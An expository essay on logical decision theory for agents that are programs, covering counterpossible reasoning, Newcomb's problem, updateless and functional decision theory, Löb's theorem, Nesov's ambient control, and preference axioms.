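# Logical frameworks for agents that reason about the consequences of their own outputs

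## Background: decision problems, programs and proofs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Since 2009, a small body of work has applied it to an agent that is a computer program, in a world that is also a program. Much of this work appeared in posts on the forum LessWrong and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The simplest setup has two programs that take no input. The agent program, A(), computes an action. The world program, U(), depends in some way on A() and computes the resulting utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent.

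Both programs are deterministic, so the code of A() logically determines its one output. To choose well, the agent has to compare that output with others, which means working out what U() would return if A() returned something it does not in fact return. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such a supposition a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible. People seem to reason well enough about some counterpossibles. For example, computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answers are quick to check were also quick to solve), and the description would still seem right after somebody had proved that P and NP differ. As far as Soares and Fallenstein knew in 2015, nobody had a formal method for evaluating counterpossibles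 that a decision theory could use.

### Two problems and two theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes a version in which a being that has never been known to be wrong has already predicted the agent's choice. The being put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

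| | Prediction: opaque box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs has the same structure. Two players each cooperate or defect, without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players are copies of one deterministic program, so their moves are certain to match, and both players know they are copies.

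Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. They disagree about how to interpret "if the agent performs the act".

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The prediction has already been made, so the probability q that the million is in the box is the same whatever the agent does. Taking one box is therefore worth 1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth 1,000 more for every value of q. Against a copy that cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection. Its defenders know that agents who take one box leave richer, but they answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.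 Some add that it may be rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational.

In evidential decision theory, the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, so an act counts as evidence about the state of the world. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. By the same reasoning, it recommends cooperating with the copy, which yields 2 instead of 1. The standard objection is that an act can be evidence of an outcome without influencing it. For example, if a medical condition causes both a harmless, pleasant habit and a later illness, giving up the habit would remove a symptom without preventing the illness. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory itself recommends taking both boxes once agents reflect on their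 own beliefs and desires, because these already contain any information the act could give about the prediction.

Both theories run into problems when the agent is a program. To apply the causal theory, one draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into the agent's action, and sets the action by hand. For two copies of one program, this means changing one output while holding the other fixed, which is logically impossible. It is also unclear where to cut when the agent runs on several machines at once. The evidential theory uses the probability of a state given an act, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. An agent that has worked out its own output from its code gives every other act probability zero, so the formula divides by zero for those acts.

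### Updateless decision theory and its missing part

Wei Dai proposed another approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post of 13 August 2009 (Dai 2009). The post contains the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), though it does not yet use that name, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code S and an input X, which represents all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The question is what follows from S returning Y rather than Z on this input.

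Some consequences of S returning Y on input X are computational, because every program that calls S on X receives Y. Others are logical. If a program calls a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S, then the choice of Y also determines what that program does, even though S appears nowhere in its code. If S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, the choice of Y partly determines what the program does. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S. On this view, both players in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma do whatever the algorithm returns, so it should return cooperation, which gives each player 2 instead of 1. Soares and Fallenstein credit Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with independently finding that one should vary the algorithm's output rather than the motion of one piece of hardware. Functional decision theory later started from this idea.

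This matters even when the copy is inexact. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperation yields 1.6 on average and defection 1.4. The two moves yield the same average when the opponent matches the agent 75 per cent of the time.

In Dai's procedure, the algorithm has a list of world programs P1, P2, P3, ... and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over those runs, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It keeps a world program even when an observation seems to rule it out, which is why the theory is called "updateless". UDT in general is the view that an agent should choose the policy that is best according to its prior, without first conditioning on its observations.

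Dai's first example is Counterfactual Mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months before. The agent starts with 100 dollars, and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent may hand over the 100 dollars. On tails, a predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that pays ends with 0 or 10,100 dollars, an average of 5,050, and an agent that refuses ends with 100 either way. Causal and evidential agents refuse once they have seen heads, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. Dai's algorithm pays because it still counts the payoff in the tails program after seeing heads.

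This first version picks an output for each input separately. A corrected version computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, adopts the best mapping, and then looks up the output for the input it received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states this version formally. The two versions are the same for an agent program without inputs.

The result in Counterfactual Mugging depends on the premise that returning "give" makes the predictor more likely to have predicted "give". Dai's algorithm gets this premise from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. He listed uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem, along with the faithful translation of human preferences into preferences about programs, and he described the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty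 as a placeholder. He did not say how the subroutine works, so his algorithm leaves open the hard part of the puzzle, which is to determine what would follow from an output that the program does not give. The logical frameworks try to fill this gap with proofs. In the basic design, the agent program searches for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and acts on the best one it finds.

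### Theories, proofs and false premises

A formal theory is a set of sentences in a precise language that contains everything that follows logically from its axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Most of the work on logical agents uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation S (which adds one), addition and multiplication. Two of them, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), give a short proof that 1 + 1 = 2: S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0.

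PA also has the principle of induction, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Peano Arithmetic* presents as an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula. If zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. For example, 0 + x = x holds for zero, and if it holds for x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx, so it holds for every number.

PA can describe programs because we can code any text as a number and express a computation as a relation between numbers. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that even a theory much weaker than PA can represent every computable function. If a program halts and returns 1, PA proves that it returns 1.

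The "if ... then" in these theories is material implication. "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a false premise implies anything. For example, "if 0 = 1, then 7 is even" is a theorem of PA. This follows from the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction implies every sentence. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and if not-P also holds, Q follows. Now suppose that A() returns 1 and that PA proves it. Then PA also proves both "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 0". Material implication therefore does not distinguish good consequences of the untaken action from bad ones, and it does not support the intuition that some counterpossibles are right and others wrong.

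A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Consistency matters because, by explosion, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers.

### Programs and theories that refer to themselves

An agent that reasons about its own output needs a description of its own code, and a program can construct this description without circularity. Similarly, anyone who obeys the following instruction prints the instruction itself: *Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this trick, so a programmer may write any program as if it already had its own source code. The Diagonal Lemma does the same for sentences.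 For any property that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property.

One such property is provability. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express "y codes a proof in PA of the sentence coded by x". The provability predicate is the formula "there is a y that codes a proof of x", and logicians shorten "PA proves S" in this arithmetical form to □S. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, and PA proves it, because the code of the short proof above is a number with the required property. Three facts about the box carry most of the later arguments:

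1. If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
2. PA proves that if □(S → T) and □S, then □T.
3. PA proves that if □S, then □□S.

If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as "0 is not equal to 0", the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove this sentence. The same holds for any consistent theory that has mechanically checkable axioms and is strong enough for the three facts to hold. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent in PA to ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first fact and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent PA does not prove G. PA can formalise this argument and so proves "if PA is consistent, then G is not provable". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which only an inconsistent PA can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's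 Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that mathematicians may still establish a theory's consistency by an argument from outside it.

An exercise in Schwarz's book shows that a consistent theory need not be sound. The exercise adds to PA the axiom □⊥, which means "PA proves a contradiction". If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA would refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, but it is not sound because □⊥ is false.

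PA is sound, so every sentence of the form □S → S ("if PA proves S, then S") is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves such a sentence "only in the trivial case" that it already proves S (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). This result is Löb's theorem, and its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in PA to □L → S.

1. By the first two facts, PA proves that □L implies □(□L → S), and hence that □L and □□L together imply □S.
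2. By the third fact □L implies □□L, so □L alone implies □S.
3. By assumption □S implies S, so □L implies S.
4. But "□L implies S" is just what L is equivalent to, so PA proves L, and therefore □L.
5. From □L and step 3, PA proves S.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which S is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem has odd effects for agent programs. Let A() return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1", and 2 otherwise. PA proves from this definition that □(A() = 1) implies A() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() = 1, so the program returns 1. This is odd because the definition seems to allow either output. If there is a proof the program returns 1, if there is none it returns 2, and neither supposition seems to contradict itself.

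That program has to settle whether a proof exists, which an ordinary program cannot do in general. It can generate every string of symbols in turn and check each one, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes. This search eventually finds a proof if there is one. If there is none, the search may run forever, and no one can tell just by running it that it will. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Theorists therefore often give the agent a halting oracle, an imagined device that can decide this. To learn whether a sentence is provable, the agent asks the oracle whether the search for its proof halts. For example, if PA is consistent, a program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and stops when it finds one will never stop. Running it for a billion years would not establish this, but the oracle would report it at once. No one can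 build an agent with such an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define what it means to choose the best action, which does not require a program that can run.

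## Deciding what the agent controls

An ordinary control problem specifies which variables the controller may set. The designer of a heating system, for example, knows how room temperature depends on the heater's setting and looks for the setting with the best result. The world program U() has no such variable. Its code alone determines its output, so it isn't obvious what the agent could choose. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains how an agent can control such a program. Nesov also argues that marking the controlled variable in advance can lead the agent to the wrong answer.

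### Three versions of Newcomb's problem

Nesov writes agent() for the agent program and world() for the world program. Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both. His starting point is a model of Newcomb's problem by Vladimir Slepnev, which looks like this in lightly adapted notation:

```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
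    return box2, plus box1 if agent() == 2
```

The line for box2 represents the predictor, and the last line represents the agent's move. The program returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2. agent() takes no input either, so a programmer could replace both calls to it with its full code. The resulting program would contain nothing that anyone could single out as the control variable, so the two calls can't be treated as a hidden parameter.

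In the second version, the predictor is a separate program:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2, plus box1 if agent() == 2
```

The agent knows that agent2() computes the same output as agent(), though the two programs may otherwise differ. If the agent regards only the visible call to agent() as its action, it treats box2 as a constant with unknown value b. It calculates that returning 1 yields b and returning 2 yields b + 1,000, so it returns 2. The predictor agent2() therefore also returns 2, and world2() returns 1,000. The agent's mistake is using the same b for both actions, because b is 1,000,000 if it returns 1 and 0 if it returns 2.

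A reader of the post asked why the agent should not run the world program once for each possible action, substituting that action for every call to agent(), and return the action that scores best. This works for world(), but in world2() the substitution does not replace agent2(), so the agent makes the same mistake.

The third version has an explicit parameter:

```
world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
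    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2, plus box1 if action == 2
```

Here the agent is given a problem statement in which the value agent() returns becomes the argument of world3. The problem is the same as in world2(), but the notation makes the wrong answer look like the only possible one, because world3(2) is 1,000 greater than world3(1) whatever agent2() returns. The parameter correctly shows how the result depends on agent(), but it hides the equally important dependence through agent2().

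Nesov's remedy is to define a program world3′() that takes no input and returns world3(agent()). After substitution, this is the same program as world2(). The agent must then work out every dependence from the definitions of agent(), agent2() and the world, and has no reason to favour the dependence that used to be a parameter.

A later LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), describes causal decision theory in the same setting. Its causal agent runs each function in the world program for a limited number of steps. If a function doesn't finish in time, the agent replaces its output with an unknown. The agent's own output is always an unknown, because a program that tries to simulate itself in full never finishes. The agent assigns probabilities to the other unknowns and picks the best value for its own. In world2() it treats agent2() as an independent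 unknown and takes both boxes. According to the discussion below the post, the same agent takes only one box in world(), where both calls have the same name and so share one unknown. Its choice therefore depends on how the problem is written.

The post proposes fixing this with a "correlator", a module that compares source code and looks for proofs that two functions give the same output. One commenter doubted that running and comparing code would be enough, because an agent needs a general theorem prover with the laws of addition to see that f() + g() equals g() + f() when both functions take too much computation to run.

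### Settling an output that is already determined

Even when the code of world2() determines its output, the agent may be unable to work out that output from the logical facts it knows and can derive. Nesov points out that statements about the agent's own decision, such as "agent() = 1", are unusual because the agent can make them true or false by deciding, even though it usually cannot derive whether they are true.

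The agent can therefore reason about world2() as follows:

1. It knows that agent2() returns whatever agent() returns.
2. If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1, so box2 holds 1,000,000 and world2() returns 1,000,000.
3. If agent() = 2, then agent2() = 2, so box2 is empty and world2() returns 1,000.
4. It returns 1, which makes the premise of step 2 true and so settles the output of world2().

The conclusion of step 3 is false because world2() returns 1,000,000, but the implication is still true because its premise is also false. Nesov uses the term "moral argument" for a proved implication that the agent may act on. The agent bases its decision on the implication in step 2, and acting on it makes its premise true.

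Nesov uses the term ambient control for an agent's control over any fixed definition whose value it can prove depends on its action, wherever the agent appears in that definition. He describes the agent as initially "nowhere and everywhere", and part of its work is to find out where its decision makes a difference. The LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* classes the theory as a variant of updateless decision theory that uses first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") in place of Dai's mathematical intuition module. On this view, an agent controls which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. For example, the agent's action determines which number the expression "the number that world2() returns" refers to, although the expression itself stays the same.

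The idea had several sources. Yudkowsky had suggested, in discussing his timeless decision theory, that a decision might control the world at points beyond the agent's own location. This raised the question of which dependences to write into a problem. Dai meant his algorithm to infer them automatically. Slepnev then found an algorithm that proves the necessary implications in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so ambient control is possible in at least one nontrivial problem.

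The discussion under Nesov's post suggests that a program without inputs can represent an agent that observes things if the program's single output is another program. The second program takes observations and returns actions, so the agent makes one unconditional choice of a conditional plan.

### Cutting a causal graph

Judea Pearl's causal graphs are the standard way to mark what an agent controls. Each variable in the graph has arrows from its direct causes, and the probability of a complete outcome is a product with one factor for each variable. In Newcomb's problem, let r be the agent's predisposition, a its act, f the prediction and u the utility. The predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, so

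P(r, a, f, u) = P(r) × P(a | r) × P(f | r) × P(u | a, f).

To evaluate one-boxing, the causal theorist deletes the factor P(a | r) and sets a to "one box" in the remaining factors. Pearl writes this operation as do(a = one box). The factor P(f | r) is unchanged, so the prediction has the same probability under both acts.

Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) uses such graphs to interpret the phrase "if I were to perform A". Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had interpreted such phrases using the possible world most similar to ours in which the premise holds. Pearl objects that their theory is too general because it leaves out basic features of causation, such as asymmetry and agreement with the order of time. These features determine the result in decision problems about predictors. A graph that respects the order of time has no arrow from the act to an earlier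 prediction, so the causal theorist's "action" node works like the parameter of world3.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep Pearl's method but intervene on a different node. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes causal decision theory as placing the agent outside its own model of the world, and functional decision theory as including the agent's decision process in the model.

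The theory relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, even if neither affects the other. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, since the colour of one would have been the same even if the other had been a different colour. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe writes down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the calculator had given a different one.

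For an agent with a probability distribution P, a graph G, observations x and utility V, the two theories choose as follows:

- Causal decision theory picks the action a with the highest expected value of V given do(ACT = a) and the observations x.
- Functional decision theory picks the a with the highest expected value of V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a).

FDT(P, G, x) is a node for the output of the agent's own decision function on these inputs. The model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. This self-reference causes no problem, by Kleene's recursion theorem, and the agent need not know the variable's value in advance. In Newcomb's problem, this node has arrows to both the act and the prediction. One-boxing and two-boxing therefore get the same expected values as in evidential decision theory, and the agent takes one box.

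MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that functional decision theory combines, choosing a policy updatelessly and imagining changes to logical facts. The first is enough to produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even in an ordinary causal graph, because the prediction depends on the policy. It does not produce cooperation between twins, because if the same source code was compiled on two machines, physically changing one compiled policy doesn't change the other. To cooperate, the agent must also imagine the source code compiling differently everywhere, which is a change to a logical fact. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma therefore separates the question of what the agent controls from the question of whether it chooses updatelessly.

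Nobody has explained where the logical graph comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's beliefs on the supposition that the sentence is true. They could not define one, so their formula takes the graph as given. They call discovering such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. The problem of supposing something logically impossible remains even if the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, an alternative they considered because using a different function seems possible. The predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so to keep the prediction accurate, the agent would have to suppose that this function behaved like the substitute, which is logically impossible.

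MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem. In the causal case, an experimenter can in principle learn the effects of an act by randomly assigning acts to many similar agents in the same situation, provided the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. But nobody can randomly assign outputs to a mathematical function. Soares and Fallenstein describe two further obstacles. A method for building the graph would have to recognise the agent's algorithm when an opponent runs it in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. It would also need a rule for how a change at one algorithm's node affects other algorithms, including those that only correlate with the agent's or that rely on a rough model of it.

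MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an evidential theory may be an adequate substitute, with an updateless agent choosing the policy that is best by ordinary conditional probability. This approach needs only statistics about agents and outcomes, and it agrees with functional decision theory in most of the problems they consider. But a program that has worked out its own policy still faces the earlier difficulty, because every other policy has probability zero.

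Ambient control does not use the graph. Soares and Fallenstein note that if the world is a program, a proof of what follows from "A() = a" identifies the agent implicitly, wherever it appears in the code. However, the agent needs such a proof. It can prove what world2() returns because it can prove that agent2() matches agent(). If it knows only that a predictor is right 99 times in 100, it has no such implication to prove, whereas the graph of Yudkowsky and Soares includes the figure of 0.99 directly. The proof search also has to find the dependence that the graph supplies.

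### "Sees to it that"

Philosophers of action had a formal account of agency long before these programs. STIT logic, which Nuel Belnap, John Horty and others developed from the 1980s, takes its name from the phrase "sees to it that". Belnap's *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) treats "a sees to it that Q" as a construction that turns one sentence, Q, into another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action*, the theory usually has no separate category of actions and describes agents only by what they bring about.

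The standard models, set out in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), are trees of moments. Each moment has a single past but may have several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. The histories that pass through a moment fall into non-overlapping groups, one for each choice open to the agent. By choosing, the agent restricts the course of events to one group. The agent sees to it that Q if Q holds in every history of that group.

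A sentence that holds in every history through the moment is settled, and no choice affects it. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gives the usual refinement, deliberative stit, under which an agent sees to it that Q only if its choice guarantees Q and Q is not already settled. This fits the intuition that nobody controls what would have happened anyway.

The definition of deliberative stit is never satisfied in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every later truth. The tree then has no branches, so only one history passes through each moment. That history forms a single group, so the agent has only one "choice", and every true sentence is settled. Without the refinement, the agent would see to every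 truth, including the date of the next eclipse.

Suppose we let the future branch anyway, so that the twins' shared program might return either move. STIT logic also assumes that agents are independent, meaning that any choice open to one is compatible with any choice open to another. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) lists this assumption among the reasons the logic is complex. The assumption fails for the twins, because there is no history in which one cooperates and the other defects. We could reinterpret the branches as possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out, which would bring the model closer to ambient control. The logic would then describe the limits of the agent's knowledge, and "settled" would mean something like "provable".

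### Correlation or control

A critic may accept all the proofs and still object to the word "control", on the grounds that the equal outputs of agent() and agent2() are only perfectly correlated. Nothing passes from one program to the other, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor finished before the agent began.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin case, each twin gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. By the critic's calculation, a causal agent that is 99 per cent sure its twin will defect values defecting at 11,000 dollars and cooperating at 10,000. But exact copies with identical inputs always make the same move, so they get 1,000,000 each whenever they cooperate. The figure of 10,000 gives 99 per cent of the weight to an outcome that cannot happen, in which one twin cooperates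 and the other defects.

The same reasoning extends to the past. Suppose an engineer copies a deterministic program on Monday, stores the copy, and has the original make a decision on Friday. Monday's state and the program's rules already fixed Friday's answer. By deciding on Friday, the program settles what Monday's state was always going to lead to, and the stored copy will give the same answer if the engineer runs it later with the same inputs. The decision does not change Monday's events from one thing to another. But no decision changes the future of a deterministic world in that sense either, and people still say they control parts of it. Anyone who accepts that choice is possible in a deterministic world therefore already accepts that an agent can control something without changing it.

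Some who agree that the twins should cooperate still reject the claim that each twin controls the other. In their view, a shared decision algorithm controls what both twins do, and it can control only events that come after someone first runs it or works out its result. The predictor worked out the result before filling the box, so the algorithm controls the box's contents. On this account, the predictor also needs to model only part of a person. For example, it might reliably foresee that I will take one box without knowing what I would draw on a sheet of paper.

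For humans, these descriptions differ partly in what "I" refers to, and both recommend the same moves. In the present framework, the agent is the program A(), which many machines could run, so the agent already is the algorithm. The code of Nesov's agent2() may look nothing like that of agent(), so it is unclear whether running agent2() counts as running the same algorithm. Ambient control works without settling this, because a proof that the outputs agree is enough.

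Control seems to have a direction, however, and equality does not, so the fact that agent() equals agent2() doesn't settle whether the agent controls the predictor or the predictor controls the agent. One plausible answer is that control belongs to the program that chooses its output by comparing consequences. The agent returns 1 because it compared what would follow from 1 with what would follow from 2. A sheet of paper with "1" written on it also matches the agent's output, but the "1" is not there because of such a comparison, unless the person who wrote it made one. If both programs choose by comparing consequences, they have an equal claim to control the result.

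Requiring provable dependence also excludes many ordinary correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares restate the standard objection to evidential decision theory using a lesion that causes both a fatal cancer and a love of smoking, though smoking is harmless. An agent using their functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion does not compute or model its decision. MacDermott and colleagues caution that philosophers question whether this problem is well defined. The doubt is reasonable, because if the lesion works by altering the agent's decision process, the agent that reasons about the problem may not be the one that the statistics describe.

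A causal theorist can accept that "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000" is a theorem and still deny that it shows what taking both boxes would cause, given what is already in the box. She disagrees about which kind of "if" should guide choice, and no proof inside arithmetic can settle that.

### Controlling arithmetic

Because arithmetic can describe programs, "world2() returns 1,000,000" is a statement about numbers. An agent that determines whether this statement is true by choosing a box therefore determines an arithmetical truth. The same reasoning applies to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly generated program halts, whose digits encode the answers to halting questions. Some of the possible programs call the agent and halt only if it returns 1, so the agent's action determines whether they contribute to the constant.

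The agent can control some arithmetical facts, but only a narrow set. The output of A() is an arithmetical fact, so if the agent chooses its action, it settles that fact and whatever follows from it. To control a statement S, the agent needs proofs that S holds if it returns 1 and fails if it returns 2. It has no such control over statements that PA proves outright, such as the value of 6288 + 1048. When PA proves S, it also proves both "if A() = 1, then S" and "if A() = 2, then S", so the choice makes no difference. For an open question such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes, the agent has no proof that connects the answer to its action. Yudkowsky and Soares remain agnostic about what kind of thing a computation or a logical object is, and ambient control does not require a view on that.

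This test depends on the agent not knowing its own output. If the agent could prove that A() is not 2, it could also prove, by the principle of explosion, that A() = 2 implies 6288 + 1048 = 7. Under the definition, the agent would then control the sum.

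## Writing down what the agent prefers

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, the world program returns a sum of money, and the agent prefers more money to less. Nesov's sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), allows much more general goals by replacing the world program with a set of axioms that define one quantity, the actual utility. Nesov calls these axioms the agent's preference.

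### Two constants and their axioms

Nesov starts from the theory in which the agent reasons, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). He adds two constant symbols to its language, A for the actual action and U for the actual utility, each with its own axioms.

The axiom for A comes from the agent's code. Some formula w(x) of PA describes the output of agent(), so if agent() returns 1, PA proves w(1) and refutes w(2). The axiom for A is w(A). Since PA also proves that the program has only one output, A = 1 follows. If the agent's goal is the output of a world program, the axiom for U has the same form. Moral arguments can then be written without any code, as in "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000".

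Definitions extend a theory by adding theorems that mention the new symbols, but they add none in the old language alone. Logicians call this a conservative extension. The requirement also rules out a form of cheating, in which somebody adds the sentence "agent() = 1" to the preference. That sentence is a claim about how a program runs, and if the program returns 2, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.

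If the agent returns 1, "A = 1" is a theorem. But the agent must act before it proves this, because an agent that knew its own action could prove anything about the other actions. The obvious proof retraces the agent's whole computation, so it takes longer than the computation does. Nesov therefore separates what the theory can prove from what the agent can prove before it acts. The limit on the agent might be a maximum number of proof steps, a time limit, or a list of sentences that end the search as soon as the agent proves one of them.

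### Why the number is not the preference

Suppose the agent can return 1 or 2, and compare two axioms for U:

- fixed definition: U = 5 × 2
- dependent definition: U = 5 × (3 − agent())

The agent looks for the best moral argument and returns 1 if there is a tie.

| | Fixed definition | Dependent definition |
|---|---|---|
| If A = 1 | U = 10 | U = 10 |
| If A = 2 | U = 10 | U = 5 |
| The agent returns | 1 | 1 |
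| Actual utility | 10 | 10 |

The actual utility is 10 in both cases, but the agent influences it only under the dependent definition. Someone who knew only the number 10 could not tell the two cases apart or work out what the agent was trying to achieve. Nesov describes the difference with the philosophical terms "sense" and "denotation". Both definitions denote 10, but the agent needs a definition's sense, which is how it picks out the number, and the two definitions do this in different ways.

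Knowing the number can even be incompatible with controlling it. Suppose the agent has the dependent definition and proves U = 10 with time left.

1. It also proves that if A = 2, then U = 5.
2. Combining the two, it proves that if A = 2, then U is both 10 and 5.
3. By explosion, it proves that if A = 2, then U = 1,000.
4. This is the best moral argument it has, so it returns 2.
5. Now A = 2 is a theorem, and the theory proves that 10 equals 5.

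A consistent theory does not prove this, so an agent that reasons in such a theory can't already know that U = 10 when it reaches step 1. Under the fixed definition, the same knowledge is harmless because no action leads to any other value.

### Definitions that are not programs

The agent only proves things about U and never runs its definition, so the definition need not be a program. Suppose an agent's goal is that nobody ever presses a certain button. If history is infinitely long, no program can check all of it and confirm that the button is never pressed, because somebody might still press it later. An axiom can express the goal: U = 1 if, for every time t, nobody presses the button at t, and otherwise U = 0. The agent may be able to prove that one of its actions permanently disables the button, and then act on that proof.

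Nesov first describes the construction with an outcome O in place of U, where O can be any mathematical structure, such as a real number or an infinite set. The agent uses outcomes only to rank its moral arguments, so the construction can use utilities directly. The definition of A need not be a program either, as long as it picks out the right action.

Ambient control requires that the definition determine the thing it defines, but the thing itself need not be deterministic. The axioms could describe a world with no laws of motion. Nesov concludes that nothing is in principle exempt from ambient control, because one can define anything with axioms. In practice, many definitions will be like U = 5 × 2, which has the same value whatever the agent does.

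### Possible actions and possible worlds

To act on a moral argument, the agent has to turn the argument's premise into behaviour. It cannot perform "A", because A is only a name for whatever it ends up doing. It needs a list of possible actions, each written as an expression that it can recognise as a string of text and carry out directly. Without the list, "if A = A, then U = U" would count as a moral argument, although it gives no guidance.

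In a discussion below the post, Nesov stressed that he meant this literally. The strings "2+2" and "5" might both be wired to pull the second lever, while the string "4" is wired to nothing. An agent that had proved something good about "4" could not act on it until it had restated the result in terms of "2+2". The machine's wiring determines which lever each string pulls, regardless of which numbers the strings represent in the theory.

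The agent also needs a list of possible utilities in a form it can compare. From the dependent definition, the agent can prove "if A = 2, then U = 5 × (3 − agent())", but it cannot rank this expression against 10 until it uses the premise to evaluate the expression. A moral argument is therefore a sentence of the form "if A = X, then U = Y", where X is on the list of possible actions and Y is on the list of possible utilities.

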